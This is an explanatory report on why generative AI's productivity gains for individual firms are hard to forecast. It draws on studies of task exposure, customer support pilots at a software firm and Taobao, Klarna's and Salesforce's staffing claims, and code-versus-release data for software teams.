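# Why a firm's gain from AI is hard to predict, and which cost structures and labour markets are most exposed

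## How time saved on a task becomes a firm's gain, or fails to

The productivity effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on a firm is the change in the firm's output or production costs once its staff work with AI. Economists have studied this effect closely since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to write, summarise, answer questions and produce code. Most of the evidence concerns single tasks. Researchers give some workers an AI tool, withhold it from others, and compare how long the two groups take to write a report or answer a customer's query. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI, puts the usual gain at 20–60% in controlled studies and 15–30% in most experiments in real workplaces.

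A firm's owners want to know how much more the firm will sell, how much it will save and how many people it will need. They can't work this out from the time saved on individual tasks. A firm can gain very little even when its staff work faster, partly because of simple arithmetic.

### Tasks, exposure and productivity

In this field, a task is a unit of work that belongs to a particular occupation. American researchers mostly take their tasks from O\*NET, a database of occupations. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used a version that lists 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. An online merchant's tasks, for example, include e-mailing customers to confirm their orders.

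Exposure is the share of a job's or a firm's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. Human raters and GPT-4 separately judged which tasks met this test. Tasks that met it with a chatbot alone were classed as directly exposed, and tasks that would need more software built around the model were classed separately. An occupation's low score counts only its directly exposed tasks, its middle score adds the software-dependent tasks at half weight, and its high score counts both classes in full. By the human ratings, the average occupation scored 14%, 30% and 46% on these three measures. On the middle measure, about 80% of US workers had jobs with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had jobs with more than half exposed. Industries that process information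 scored high, while manufacturing, agriculture and mining scored lower.

The ratings date from 2023 and models have improved a great deal since, so the scores are probably too low now. Rating the tasks again would not fix some of the other weaknesses. Eloundou and colleagues concede that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary and that their raters came from a narrow range of occupations. The scores also count tasks rather than hours. Barbers had reasonably high exposure, presumably because their list of tasks includes some paperwork, which takes up little of their day.

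Exposure measures what AI could do. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares theoretical capability with records of real use and finds that actual coverage is only a fraction of what is feasible. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report for OpenAI, also found that use lagged capability in every category of job, and called exposure alone "too blunt" to predict which jobs will face disruption.

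In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) built the first measure of how exposed a firm's workforce is to generative AI. The method combines exposure scores for tasks into a score for each public company, using LinkedIn data on its employees' occupations (*AI and Finance*, 2024).

Two measures of productivity matter here, and one can rise without the other. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output relative to all inputs together, including machines, materials and AI services. Suppose a firm needs 100 hours of labour to answer 1,000 calls, then buys an AI service and needs only 80. Its labour productivity has risen by a quarter, from 10 calls an hour to 12.5. But if the AI service costs as much as the 20 hours of wages it replaced, total factor productivity has not changed. Price changes can also distort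 measured productivity, because statisticians often measure output by revenue. A firm that answers the same calls but charges 10% less for them will seem to have become less productive.

### The arithmetic of a firm's saving

What a firm saves, as a share of its total cost, comes to roughly this:

*labour's cost share × share of labour in exposed tasks × time saved on those tasks × share of that time put to use, minus the AI bill and the cost of change*

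The cost of change covers the data, software, training and redesigned work that the technology needs before it produces a gain. The fourth factor, which people tend to leave out, is whether the firm can use the time saved. An hour saved lowers a firm's costs only if the firm stops paying for that hour, or fills it with work it would otherwise have paid somebody to do. An employee who finishes a draft early and then waits two days for a colleague's approval has saved the firm nothing, because the approval limits output however fast the drafting goes.

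Take two invented firms, a call-centre operator and a manufacturer, and follow $100 of cost through each.

| Per $100 of total cost | Call-centre operator | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 70.00 (70%) | 20.00 (20%) |
| Labour in exposed tasks | 42.00 (60% of labour) | 5.00 (25% of labour) |
| Value of the time saved | 12.60 (30%) | 1.50 (30%) |
| Value of the time put to use | 10.08 (80%) | 0.60 (40%) |

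The operator saves about 10% of its cost and the manufacturer 0.6%, although AI speeds up the exposed work equally in both. The largest part of the gap comes from labour's share of cost. The rest comes from how much of the work is exposed and what happens to the saved time. Call-centre agents draw similar work from a common queue, so their spare minutes add up to whole shifts that a manager can leave off the roster. The manufacturer's exposed staff do different jobs in different offices, such as buying and payroll, so the factory still needs its payroll clerk even if AI saves that clerk five hours a week.

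If the AI bill and the cost of change together come to 0.5% of total cost, the operator's net saving is 9.6% and the manufacturer's is 0.1%. Timing can also hurt the firm, because it pays for the change before it collects the saving.

Nobody knows the four factors in this calculation well. If any one of the manufacturer's factors could be anywhere from half to one and a half times its estimate, the saving before costs would range from 0.3% to 0.9%. If all four could vary that much, the saving would range from about 0.04% to 3%, with the top of the range 81 times the bottom. The two ends are unlikely, since every error would have to point the same way. But if each factor can be half its estimate, equal to it or one and a half times it, 42 of the 81 possible combinations fall outside the range from 0.3% to 0.9%. The first reason forecasts for single firms vary so widely is that they multiply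 uncertain numbers together, which multiplies the errors too.

An error of a half either way is a reasonable assumption, because the usual range for time saved in workplace experiments, 15–30%, already spans a factor of two, and other methods give other answers. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports average savings of only 1.9% across 156 work tasks. The largest saving, 11.8%, was for problem-solving and data analysis. Ten tasks took longer with AI, and the kinds of work that slowed down included customer complaint handling, which matters for call centres. With a time saving of 12% instead of 30%, the invented operator would save 4% of its cost.

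Experiments that pay people for speed and quality find much larger effects. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, either without AI or with one of thirteen models. AI raised their basic earnings per minute by 81%. The gain was $0.83 a minute on analysis and writing, but $0.18, statistically indistinguishable from zero, on tasks that required several steps with outside tools. Participants had only a chat window with limited tool access, which is quite different from today's AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The study also found that each further year of model progress cut task time by 8%, so even a firm's careful measurement of its time saving in 2025 would be out of date by now.

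The problem remains in studies of many firms. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* (Babina, 2026) reviews the available data on companies and argues that different datasets capture different things, such as inventing AI rather than using it, or real activity rather than investors' beliefs. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about firms even when each is right about its own data.

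### The same sum for a whole economy

The formula for a firm's saving resembles one that economists use for whole countries. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) starts from a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how small improvements add up. The gain in aggregate productivity equals the fraction of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. If tasks that account for 5% of the economy become 10% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.5%. The firm-level formula splits each of those two numbers into two factors. Exposure and the use of saved time determine how much work AI actually affects, while time saved and labour's cost share determine how much cheaper that work becomes.

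Economists who use this method get very different results. Acemoglu expects total factor productivity to rise by roughly 0.55% over a decade (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). Merali put his experimental results into Acemoglu's framework, multiplying an exposed share of 0.199 by a productivity gain of 1.751 and a labour share of 0.57, and got about 20%.

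For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 real conversations would have taken a professional without AI. The average time saving was about 80%. Weighted by occupation and wages, that implies an extra 1.8% of labour productivity a year for ten years. Multiplying this by labour's share of income gives an extra 1.1% or so of total factor productivity a year, or a little over 11% in a decade. The estimate assumes that the whole US economy adopts AI, leaves out the time people spend checking Claude's work after the conversation ends, and counts attempts as successes. When Anthropic later allowed for tasks at which Claude fails, its productivity estimate fell by about half, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.

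Merali's estimate is about 36 times Acemoglu's because their inputs differ. Merali allowed for ten more years of model improvement and assumed that running the models stays cheap. None of his three factors discounts for exposed tasks that firms never hand to AI. He seems closer to the truth on model improvement, given how fast models have improved. The missing discount is a more serious problem, because the firms in the invented example differ most in the share of exposed tasks they hand to AI. National statistics cannot yet settle the dispute, although Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running survey of the evidence, judged in March 2026 that the newest aggregate figures were showing signs of AI gains.

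Even an accurate national average could be a poor guide to one company's gain, because high and low values of each factor partly cancel out across thousands of firms but not within a single firm. *Queue & AI* (2026) identifies a further gap in Acemoglu's method, which does not explain how savings on tasks turn into performance when work arrives unevenly and some of it comes back for correction. AI can shorten the average job but still lengthen the queue if a few of its mistakes take very long to fix.

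### Why a saving need not mean fewer jobs

A firm that needs 20% less labour for each unit of output will employ 20% fewer people only if it sells the same amount as before. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) shows why with a short model. Let *A* be output per worker, *w* the wage and *p* the price. If labour is the only cost and competition is strong, the price equals the labour cost of a unit, *w*/*A*. The number of workers, *L*, is the quantity customers want at that price, *D*(*p*), divided by output per worker, so *L* = *D*(*p*)/*A*. When *A* rises, each unit needs less labour, which reduces employment, but the lower price brings in more orders, which increases it.

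The price elasticity of demand, ε, determines whether higher sales outweigh the labour saved per unit. It is the percentage rise in quantity sold when the price falls by 1%. If labour per unit and the price both fall by 20%, the quantity sold is multiplied by 0.8^(−ε) and the labour needed by 0.8^(1−ε). At an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise 12% and employment falls 11%. At an elasticity of 1, sales rise 25% and employment does not change. At 1.5, sales rise 40% and employment rises 12%.

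Bessen built the model to explain why rising output per worker first came with more textile jobs and later destroyed them. During the nineteenth century, American cotton mills raised output per worker almost thirtyfold, yet they employed more and more workers because people bought a hundred times as much cloth. But makers of broadwoven textiles went from over 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Bessen attributes this fall partly to trade but mostly to technology and changing demand. He argues that demand becomes less elastic as cloth gets cheaper. When cloth is expensive, many people go without, so a price cut brings in new buyers. Once most people have the cloth they want, a further cut increases sales only a little.

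It is an open question how today's office and service work compares with nineteenth-century cloth. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that economists who model automation only through production leave out demand. Richmond tried to fill the gap for over 900 occupations by asking GPT-5.4 how much more of each occupation's output customers would buy after a 10% price cut. The resulting demand elasticities were 0.3 to 0.45 for teachers and 0.8 for home health aides, with software developers and graphic designers among the most elastic. Richmond describes the figures as rough indicators, and they are no substitute for sales data.

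The threshold of 1 also depends on assumptions that few real firms meet, and relaxing them mostly makes things worse for workers. One assumption is that labour is the only cost, which is almost never true. If labour makes up 70% of cost, as at the invented call centre, 20% less labour per unit lowers the price by only 14%, and demand needs an elasticity of about 1.5 to keep everyone employed. At the manufacturer, where labour is 20% of cost, the price falls 4% and the required elasticity is about 5.5. Bessen's model also assumes that people do the extra work. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) describes a simulated labour market in which AI can fill newly created posts. Unemployment there rose by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, by 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and by 0.3 points at 8.

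A single firm, however, can often expand more easily than its industry, because cutting its price also wins customers from its rivals. The demand it faces is therefore more elastic than demand for the product as a whole. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (Choo, 2026) warns that evidence of a firm growing after it adopts AI may simply reflect business taken from competitors. In that case, the growth makes jobs safer at that firm but not at its competitors.

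### Who keeps the gain

In Bessen's model, customers receive the whole saving through a lower price. Owners would rather keep it as profit, and investors seem to have expected that they would when ChatGPT was released. Eisfeldt and colleagues tracked a portfolio that bet on firms with exposed workforces and against firms without them, and it earned 5% in the two weeks after the release. That return reflected expectations of future profits, long before any company's accounts could confirm them.

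Workers can take part of the gain as higher pay or an easier day. Some of the saved time that a firm fails to use makes workers' days easier, though this benefit doesn't appear in any accounts. AI suppliers take part of the gain through their bills, which can grow faster than planned. Uber's spending on AI, for example, exceeded its budget.

How the gain is divided between a firm and its clients depends a good deal on contracts and competition. Suppose the call-centre operator charges its clients $105 for every $100 of cost, ignoring the AI bill. While its contracts run at fixed prices, a saving of $10 triples its profit from $5 to $15. When the contracts come up for renewal, the clients, who know what AI can do, demand 10% off. Revenue falls to $94.50 against costs of $90, leaving a profit of $4.50. The operator may still have been right to buy the technology, because a rival that never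 adopted AI and has to match the new price loses $5.50 on the same work.

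## Customer support: measured gains and the staffing decisions that followed

Customer support was the first office work in which economists measured the effects of generative AI on a large scale. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 support workers at a Fortune 500 software company and its outsourcing firms. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions by chat from small businesses in the United States. In autumn 2020, about two years before ChatGPT came out, the company began giving some of them an AI assistant that ran on an early GPT model. During each chat, the assistant suggested replies, which the worker could send, change or ignore, and displayed links to technical documents.

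Only two people could train new users, so members of the same team received the assistant months apart. The share of a typical team that had it rose from about 5% in October 2020 to about 70% by January 2021. The staggered rollout let the researchers use difference-in-differences, which compares the change among adopters with the change over the same months among colleagues who had not yet adopted. The number of customer problems a worker solved per hour rose by 0.30, or 15%, from an average of 1.97. A cruder comparison that ignored differences between individual workers gave 24%, probably because those who got the assistant were already better at the job.

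Chats became 8.5% shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. Customers were about as satisfied as before, and the share of problems solved hardly changed. If workers solve 15% more problems per hour, a manager needs 13% fewer staff hours for the same number of problems.

The least skilled fifth of workers solved 36% more problems per hour with the AI assistant. The most skilled fifth solved no more than before, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as colleagues with more than six months' experience who didn't.

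Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant spread the habits of the best workers. Its supplier had trained it on past chats, marking those handled by top performers. Novices therefore saw suggestions much like what an expert would write, while experts learned little because the suggestions reflected their own habits. The chats of weaker workers came to resemble those of stronger ones. Workers who followed the suggestions most closely in their first month gained nearly 25%, compared with 10% for those who followed them least, although the first group may have had the most to gain. During outages, workers who had used the assistant still did better than they had before getting it, so they had apparently learned something from it.

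These results are nearly six years old and come from a model far weaker than today's. The researchers had no data on wages or on how many people the company later employed.

### Why support gains should be easy to forecast

AI's effect is easier to predict in customer support than in almost any other kind of work. Firms already measure problems solved, minutes per chat and customer ratings, so a small pilot can give a usable estimate. The software company's pilot, with about 50 workers, had effects similar in size to those of the full rollout. Customers also send huge numbers of queries, many of them repeats, so a model has millions of recorded answers to learn from.

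Labour is also mostly a variable cost. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre workers leave each year, so a firm can shrink its team by replacing fewer of those who leave. If it outsources support, it can order fewer hours.

Even so, applying the software company's result to Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese online marketplace, would have produced a badly wrong forecast. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial there with 5,940 support workers, all in their first year. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave a randomly chosen half of them a similar assistant. Access to it shortened chats by 1.1%, or about five seconds, compared with 3.7 minutes at the software company.

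Part of the gap comes from how often people used the tool. Taobao's workers sent one of its suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats, and Ni and colleagues estimate that using it in every chat would have cut the time by 4.1%. The rest has more to do with how long each step of a chat takes. Working out what was wrong, the step that the assistant sped up most, took 36 seconds of an average 466-second chat, so even instant diagnosis would have shortened the chat by less than 8%. After diagnosing the problem, a worker may have to contact the seller or wait for approval. This is a bottleneck, a stage that limits total output however fast the other stages become. The software company's chats lasted 43 minutes on average, and workers spent much of that time finding the technical fault.

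Chat time is also an imperfect measure of paid time, because a Taobao worker usually handles two or three chats at once. And the assistant did not reduce the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, probably because Alibaba's rules on what a worker may offer stayed the same.

As at the software company, weaker workers gained, while the quality of the best workers' service fell somewhat. Among the top fifth, ratings fell by 0.28 points on a five-point scale and slightly more customers contacted support again. Ni and colleagues found signs that these workers used the assistant to handle more chats at once, which left each customer waiting longer. A firm with mostly strong performers should expect much less than the average gain and should monitor quality as well as speed.

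### Klarna's chatbot and the cases left for people

An AI agent that answers customers itself could save far more labour than an assistant, which leaves a person in every conversation. The best-known example is the chatbot at Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In February 2024 Klarna said that the chatbot, which it built with OpenAI, was doing the work of 700 customer service workers, according to Fortune (2024). By November 2025 the company was claiming that the chatbot did the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025).

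These are Klarna's own claims, and it isn't clear what period the $60 million covers. If it is one year's saving, it is about $70,000 per worker, which seems high for support work that Klarna largely buys from outside suppliers. If it built up over the 21 months from February 2024, it is about $40,000 per worker per year.

Meanwhile, Klarna had started bringing people back. *Klarna record sales per employee thanks to AI strategy*, a post by Hansen on a consultancy's blog, attributes this to quality problems. The post is weak evidence about Klarna, but a second trial on Taobao shows how quality can decline while the averages look fine.

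*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on an AI agent that Alibaba tested on 647 workers in August 2024. The agent handled only standard queries, which made up less than a tenth of all chats, and a worker supervised each one. Across all chats, average duration fell by 3.2% and ratings did not change significantly. Chats about standard queries became 17% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Ratings on the other chats rose a little, apparently because workers could give them more attention.

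The AI agent finished 35% of its chats without help, in about a third of the time a person would have needed, though customers rated those chats 0.86 points lower. A person took over the other 65%. Compared with having a person handle them from the start, these chats took 19% longer when the query was too hard for the agent and 41% longer when the monitoring software had detected a frustrated customer. Frustrated customers were also more likely to contact Taobao again about the same problem. The workers who took over their chats replied more slowly and wrote fewer messages, perhaps because they thought the conversation was already lost.

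A count of replaced workers can therefore exaggerate the saving. The chatbot takes the quick, routine queries, and the people who remain get the hard cases and the angry customers, so their chats cost more than the old average. Current AI agents could probably finish far more than 35% of these chats alone. But as the systems improve, they take the easiest remaining cases first, so the cases left for people get harder.

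Alibaba's pay rules also limited its saving. It paid these workers per chat, at the same rate for a standard query whether or not the AI agent had done the work. Faster chats therefore let workers earn more per hour, but Alibaba's labour cost per chat would fall only if it lowered the rate.

### What Klarna's accounts show

Klarna's own workforce has shrunk. Stock Analysis' *Klarna Group plc (KLAR)* (2026) lists 6,011 employees at the end of 2022, 5,545 a year later, 3,422 at the end of 2024 and 2,907 in September 2025. In February 2026 the figure was about 3,000, according to Fortune (2026).

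The fall in Klarna's headcount is weak evidence about the chatbot, because most of the support workers it replaced would have been employed by Klarna's suppliers. Much of the fall also appears to have come before Klarna announced what the chatbot could do. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, puts the starting point at 7,400 employees in HRreview's *AI halved Klarna workforce without layoffs, says chief*, which would mean that about two-fifths of the fall had happened by the end of 2023.

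Klarna often cites its revenue per employee, which by its own account rose from $393,000 to $689,000 in the year to mid-2024 and has tripled since 2022. Halving the workforce would double the ratio even if sales stayed flat, so the smaller workforce accounts for more of the tripling than higher revenue does. In its latest quarterly figures, Klarna (2026) reports revenue of $1,009 million for the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to about $1.3 million per employee a year if the workforce is still about 3,000. But the ratio leaves out outsourced workers, so a firm can raise it just by moving work to a supplier.

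Spending on support is a better guide. Klarna spent $58 million on customer service and operations in the second quarter of 2026, up from $51 million a year earlier (Klarna, 2026). The table compares that spending with three measures of how much business Klarna did. The 2025 ratios are calculated from Klarna's published growth rates.

| Customer service and operations | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 | Change |
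|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $51m | $58m | +14% |
| Cost per active customer | $0.46 | $0.48 | +5% |
| Cost per $1,000 of purchases | $1.64 | $1.58 | −4% |
| Cost per $100 of revenue | $6.2 | $5.6 | −10% |

Klarna's support costs fell relative to revenue but rose per customer. Comparing them with revenue makes the result look better, because Klarna earned 24% more from each customer than a year earlier, and customers who spend more don't necessarily ask for more help. Klarna handles about 3.8 million transactions a day, so the cost is roughly 17 cents per transaction, including operations other than support.

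The bill had also risen the year before, from $44 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $53 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Klarna. Klarna claimed the $60 million saving when it presented its results for the latter quarter. The bill could have risen even if the saving was real, because the saving is relative to what Klarna would have spent without the chatbot, but outsiders can't check that estimate.

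Even if the chatbot saves Klarna the claimed $60 million a year, that is only $15 million a quarter, or 1.5% of the roughly $1,015 million the company spent in the second quarter of 2026. Customer service and operations together made up less than 6% of that spending. Over the previous year, the money Klarna set aside for bad loans fell from 0.56% to 0.52% of purchases, which saved about as much in the quarter as the chatbot's claimed saving. The same percentage cut in customer service costs would matter far more to a specialist call-centre operator.

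The smaller workforce may not have cut Klarna's wage bill either. Siemiatkowski said Klarna had put savings from automation into higher pay for the remaining staff, and he expected total wage costs to stay flat. If so, the remaining staff received much of the gain, and shareholders benefit only if revenue grows faster than wages.

### Attrition, layoffs and Salesforce

Siemiatkowski says Klarna shrank because "we're simply not recruiting". Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that Klarna also laid people off. He expects the company to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, again without layoffs. To reach that number, the workforce would have to shrink by about 10% a year.

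A typical support centre could shrink much faster than that. If 60% of its workers leave each year, it loses about 5% a month. By not replacing them, it could cut its hours by 13%, the saving at the software company Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, in under three months without dismissing anyone. The losses would fall on people it would otherwise have hired, who won't appear in any layoff notice.

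The assistant at the software company also made workers, especially new ones, less likely to quit. Losing a worker costs a firm an estimated $10,000 to $20,000, so lower turnover saves money that isn't counted in a calculation based on time alone. It also means a firm relying on departures to shrink its team has to wait longer.

Salesforce, an American customer-management software company, has claimed a much larger cut in support staff than Klarna did. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in a 2025 podcast interview that it had gone from about 9,000 support staff to 5,000 because AI agents were doing part of the work. Salesforce then explained that it had stopped replacing support engineers who left and had moved hundreds of employees into other roles, such as sales. The cut of about 4,000 is therefore a net change in one department and doesn't mean that 4,000 people lost their jobs.

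Salesforce's more recent layoffs are hard to connect to automated support. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round*, reports that the official notices from August 2026 do not mention AI. The Washington state notice lists technical-support engineers, but most of the jobs on it are in engineering more broadly, and 133 jobs are less than 0.2% of a workforce of about 80,000. Sunil (2026), in *Salesforce lays off more employees in new round of cuts*, reports that an earlier round in June even affected teams working on Agentforce, the company's AI-agent product.

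Salesforce has a reason to credit AI for its smaller support team, because it sells the AI. Its Agentforce product passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in May 2026, and in June Salesforce (2026) agreed to buy Fin, which makes an AI agent for customer support, for about $3.6 billion. Klarna also had a reason to publicise its gains from AI, because it had shares to sell and listed on the New York Stock Exchange in September 2025. Both companies' claims may be accurate, but "the work of 853 agents" and "4,000 fewer support staff" are poor inputs for another firm's forecast. That firm would need to know the full cost of solving a customer's problem before and after the change, including the AI bill, the outsourced hours and the cases that a person had to take over.

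## Software teams: more code, little more finished software

Unlike a support worker's reply, which goes straight to the customer, a programmer's code passes through several more stages before anyone can use it, and a gain in coding speed can shrink at each one. Researchers can track this closely because software teams' tools record nearly every step. Two large studies from 2026 found that AI greatly increased how much code developers wrote but had a much smaller effect on how much software they finished.

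### From a line of code to a release

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, divide software production into six stages. A developer writes lines of code, which make up files, and saves each set of related changes with a short description as a commit. The developer then puts one or more commits into a pull request, which is a request for colleagues to check the changes. They read the code, ask for corrections and then merge it into the main version of the project, which the team keeps in a shared store called a repository. From time to time the team packages the project as a release, a numbered version that people can install.

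Software teams do much of their work outside the code. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25–35% of the development process, with review, requirements, debugging, meetings and documentation making up the rest.

Suppose writing and testing code takes 30% of a team's time. If AI halves that time, work that took 100 hours takes 85, so the team can produce 18% more. If writing and testing took no time at all, the team could produce 43% more. These figures assume that developers who finish early can take over work from another stage. Often they can't, because the work requires specific knowledge. For example, a change to a payment system needs a reviewer who knows that system.

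### More code at 718 firms, but no clear rise in output

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Its data come from Jellyfish, a company whose software shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. The records cover about 300 million events, including code on GitHub (a site for storing and reviewing code), tasks in Jira (a program for assigning and tracking work) and calendar meetings.

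Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could use difference-in-differences, comparing changes at firms that had adopted the tools with changes at firms that adopted later or never. The comparison is fair only if both groups would have developed in the same way without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because much of the difference in timing came from security checks, legal approval and pilots, which take longer at some firms for reasons that have little to do with growth.

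AI coding assistants had small effects. Lines of code rose 12%, commits 9% and pull requests 5%, and only the rise in commits was statistically significant. AI agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, and all three increases were statistically significant.

Chen and Stratton measured finished output by counting the Jira tasks that teams completed and the larger projects or features those tasks belong to. A task is complete once its code is in use. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases were too small to distinguish from chance. The estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. The tasks might have become bigger, which would hide a real gain, so they used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer. They found no sign that the average task had grown.

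These results don't rule out a useful gain. If output rose 12% with the same payroll, labour cost per feature would fall by about 11%, before counting the cost of the AI. Even then, only two-fifths of the 30% increase in code would have reached customers. Counting tasks may miss some improvement, because a team that plans the same number of tasks every fortnight may use the time it saves to test them better.

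Firm-wide averages probably understate what heavy users gain. In an earlier analysis for Jellyfish, Chen and Stratton counted a firm as an adopter from the day it began using a business licence for either of two coding tools, regardless of how many of its developers used them. That helps explain why the effects they found on coding are at the low end of those in other studies, but it can't explain why finished output rose less than code at the same firms.

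Chen and Stratton trace the loss to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviewers had more changes to read. Reviews also took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

Jellyfish, commenting on an earlier draft, suggested other possible causes in addition to review. Teams may wait for design decisions or for other teams, or may spend the saved time on more thorough tests and tidying old code. Many firms also use AI for low-risk work such as backlogs of minor bugs, where even a large gain in speed adds little to sales.

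Chen and Stratton also found no significant effect of agents on employment. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total workforce, but for engineers alone they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. A substantial cut in engineering jobs could therefore have gone undetected. At a firm where engineers make up a fifth of the staff, losing 13.8% of them would reduce total employment by just 2.8%, which is within the 2.9% limit.

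### From commits to releases on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues studied individual developers instead of firms. They combined the public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on who used GitHub Copilot, its AI coding product. The data cover three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which arrived in 2022, suggests the next piece of code as the developer types. Interactive agents, from 2025, write and edit code across several files while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, also from 2025, work on a task alone and return a pull request.

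The researchers used a matched event study, which compares a person's weekly output before and after they first use a tool with the output of a similar person who did not use it. They drew the comparison developers from exactly one year earlier because, by 2025, so many people used AI privately that apparent non-users might have been using it too. Each comparison developer also had to be active on the matching date, since people tend to try new tools when they are busy.

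The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column is the rounded sum of the three generations' effects.

| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
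| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

Lines of code are a poor measure of work because agents tend to write verbose code. It is harder to explain away as a measurement problem that commits rose by 180% while projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. The average commit did not shrink, as it would have if AI had simply led developers to split the same work into smaller commits.

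The gains do not seem to come from developers adopting AI just as they get busy. Demirer and colleagues ran the same test on two tools without AI. Developers who bought GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had a burst of activity that soon disappeared. Those who started using Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine, settled at 23% more commits. Docker itself may make developers more productive, so 23% is a generous estimate of how much timing could add to the measured effect of AI.

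A firm should still be wary of the 180%, because it is a sum of effects on different people in different years. Nobody observed a single group of developers gaining that much. The figure is also an average of individual percentages, which gives occasional programmers a lot of weight. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 20 to 22, their average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 14% more. The most active quarter of developers made more than 20 commits a week on average and probably resemble a firm's full-time staff most closely. For them, the effects of the three generations were 21%, 62% and 7%, which add up to 90%, half of the 180%.

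The release figures are based on far fewer people, because Demirer and colleagues could calculate a percentage change only for those who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool. Releases rose 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but hardly at all among users of two rival agents. This difference may exist because Claude Code's early users were more skilled.

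A larger gap in the public data is that they leave out closed company code, and so most software that firms write for their own use or sell to other businesses. Demirer and colleagues checked their public measure against GitHub's internal records for November 2025 and found that it had identified only 24% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent. It captured 73% of those people's use of the agent, which suggests that it describes them fairly well, but it has no data on the other 76%. Chen and Stratton also found more code and a much smaller rise, if any, in finished work, which matters because their data do cover private company code.

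Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four marketplaces. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, and the number of new Android apps stopped falling. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, was the only one with no acceleration.

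Total use of the new apps did not rise. Demirer and colleagues found that the total ratings or downloads each month's new apps received in their first three months were flat or falling. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. The number of apps that pass ten ratings may still have increased, since 14% of 100,000 is more than 21% of 50,000, but then more apps are sharing the same attention. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet, but either explanation means much the same for the revenue of a company that sells apps.

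### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, a team can make up for scarce review by writing more code, but if it is below 1, extra code adds little without more review. They estimate it at 0.25, so code and the human work around it have to grow at almost the same rate.

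A simplified version of their model has only two inputs, AI-assisted work *A* and human work *H*. Output *Y* is

*Y* = (0.5*A*^−3 + 0.5*H*^−3)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If *A* and *H* both start at 1, *Y* is also 1. If AI then doubles *A* while *H* stays the same, *A*^−3 falls to one-eighth, the sum in the brackets falls to 0.5625, and *Y* rises to 1.21, so doubling the AI-assisted work raises output by 21%. Tripling it raises output by 24%. As *A* grows without limit, its term shrinks towards zero and *Y* approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26, so no amount of extra code can raise output by more than 26%.

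The equal weights of 0.5 are an assumption. Demirer and colleagues estimate a weight of 0.75 on work from the previous stage, which makes the ceiling for a single stage much higher.

| AI-assisted work, with human work fixed | Output, equal weights | Output, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | +21% | +43% |
| Tripled | +24% | +53% |
| Unlimited | +26% | +59% |

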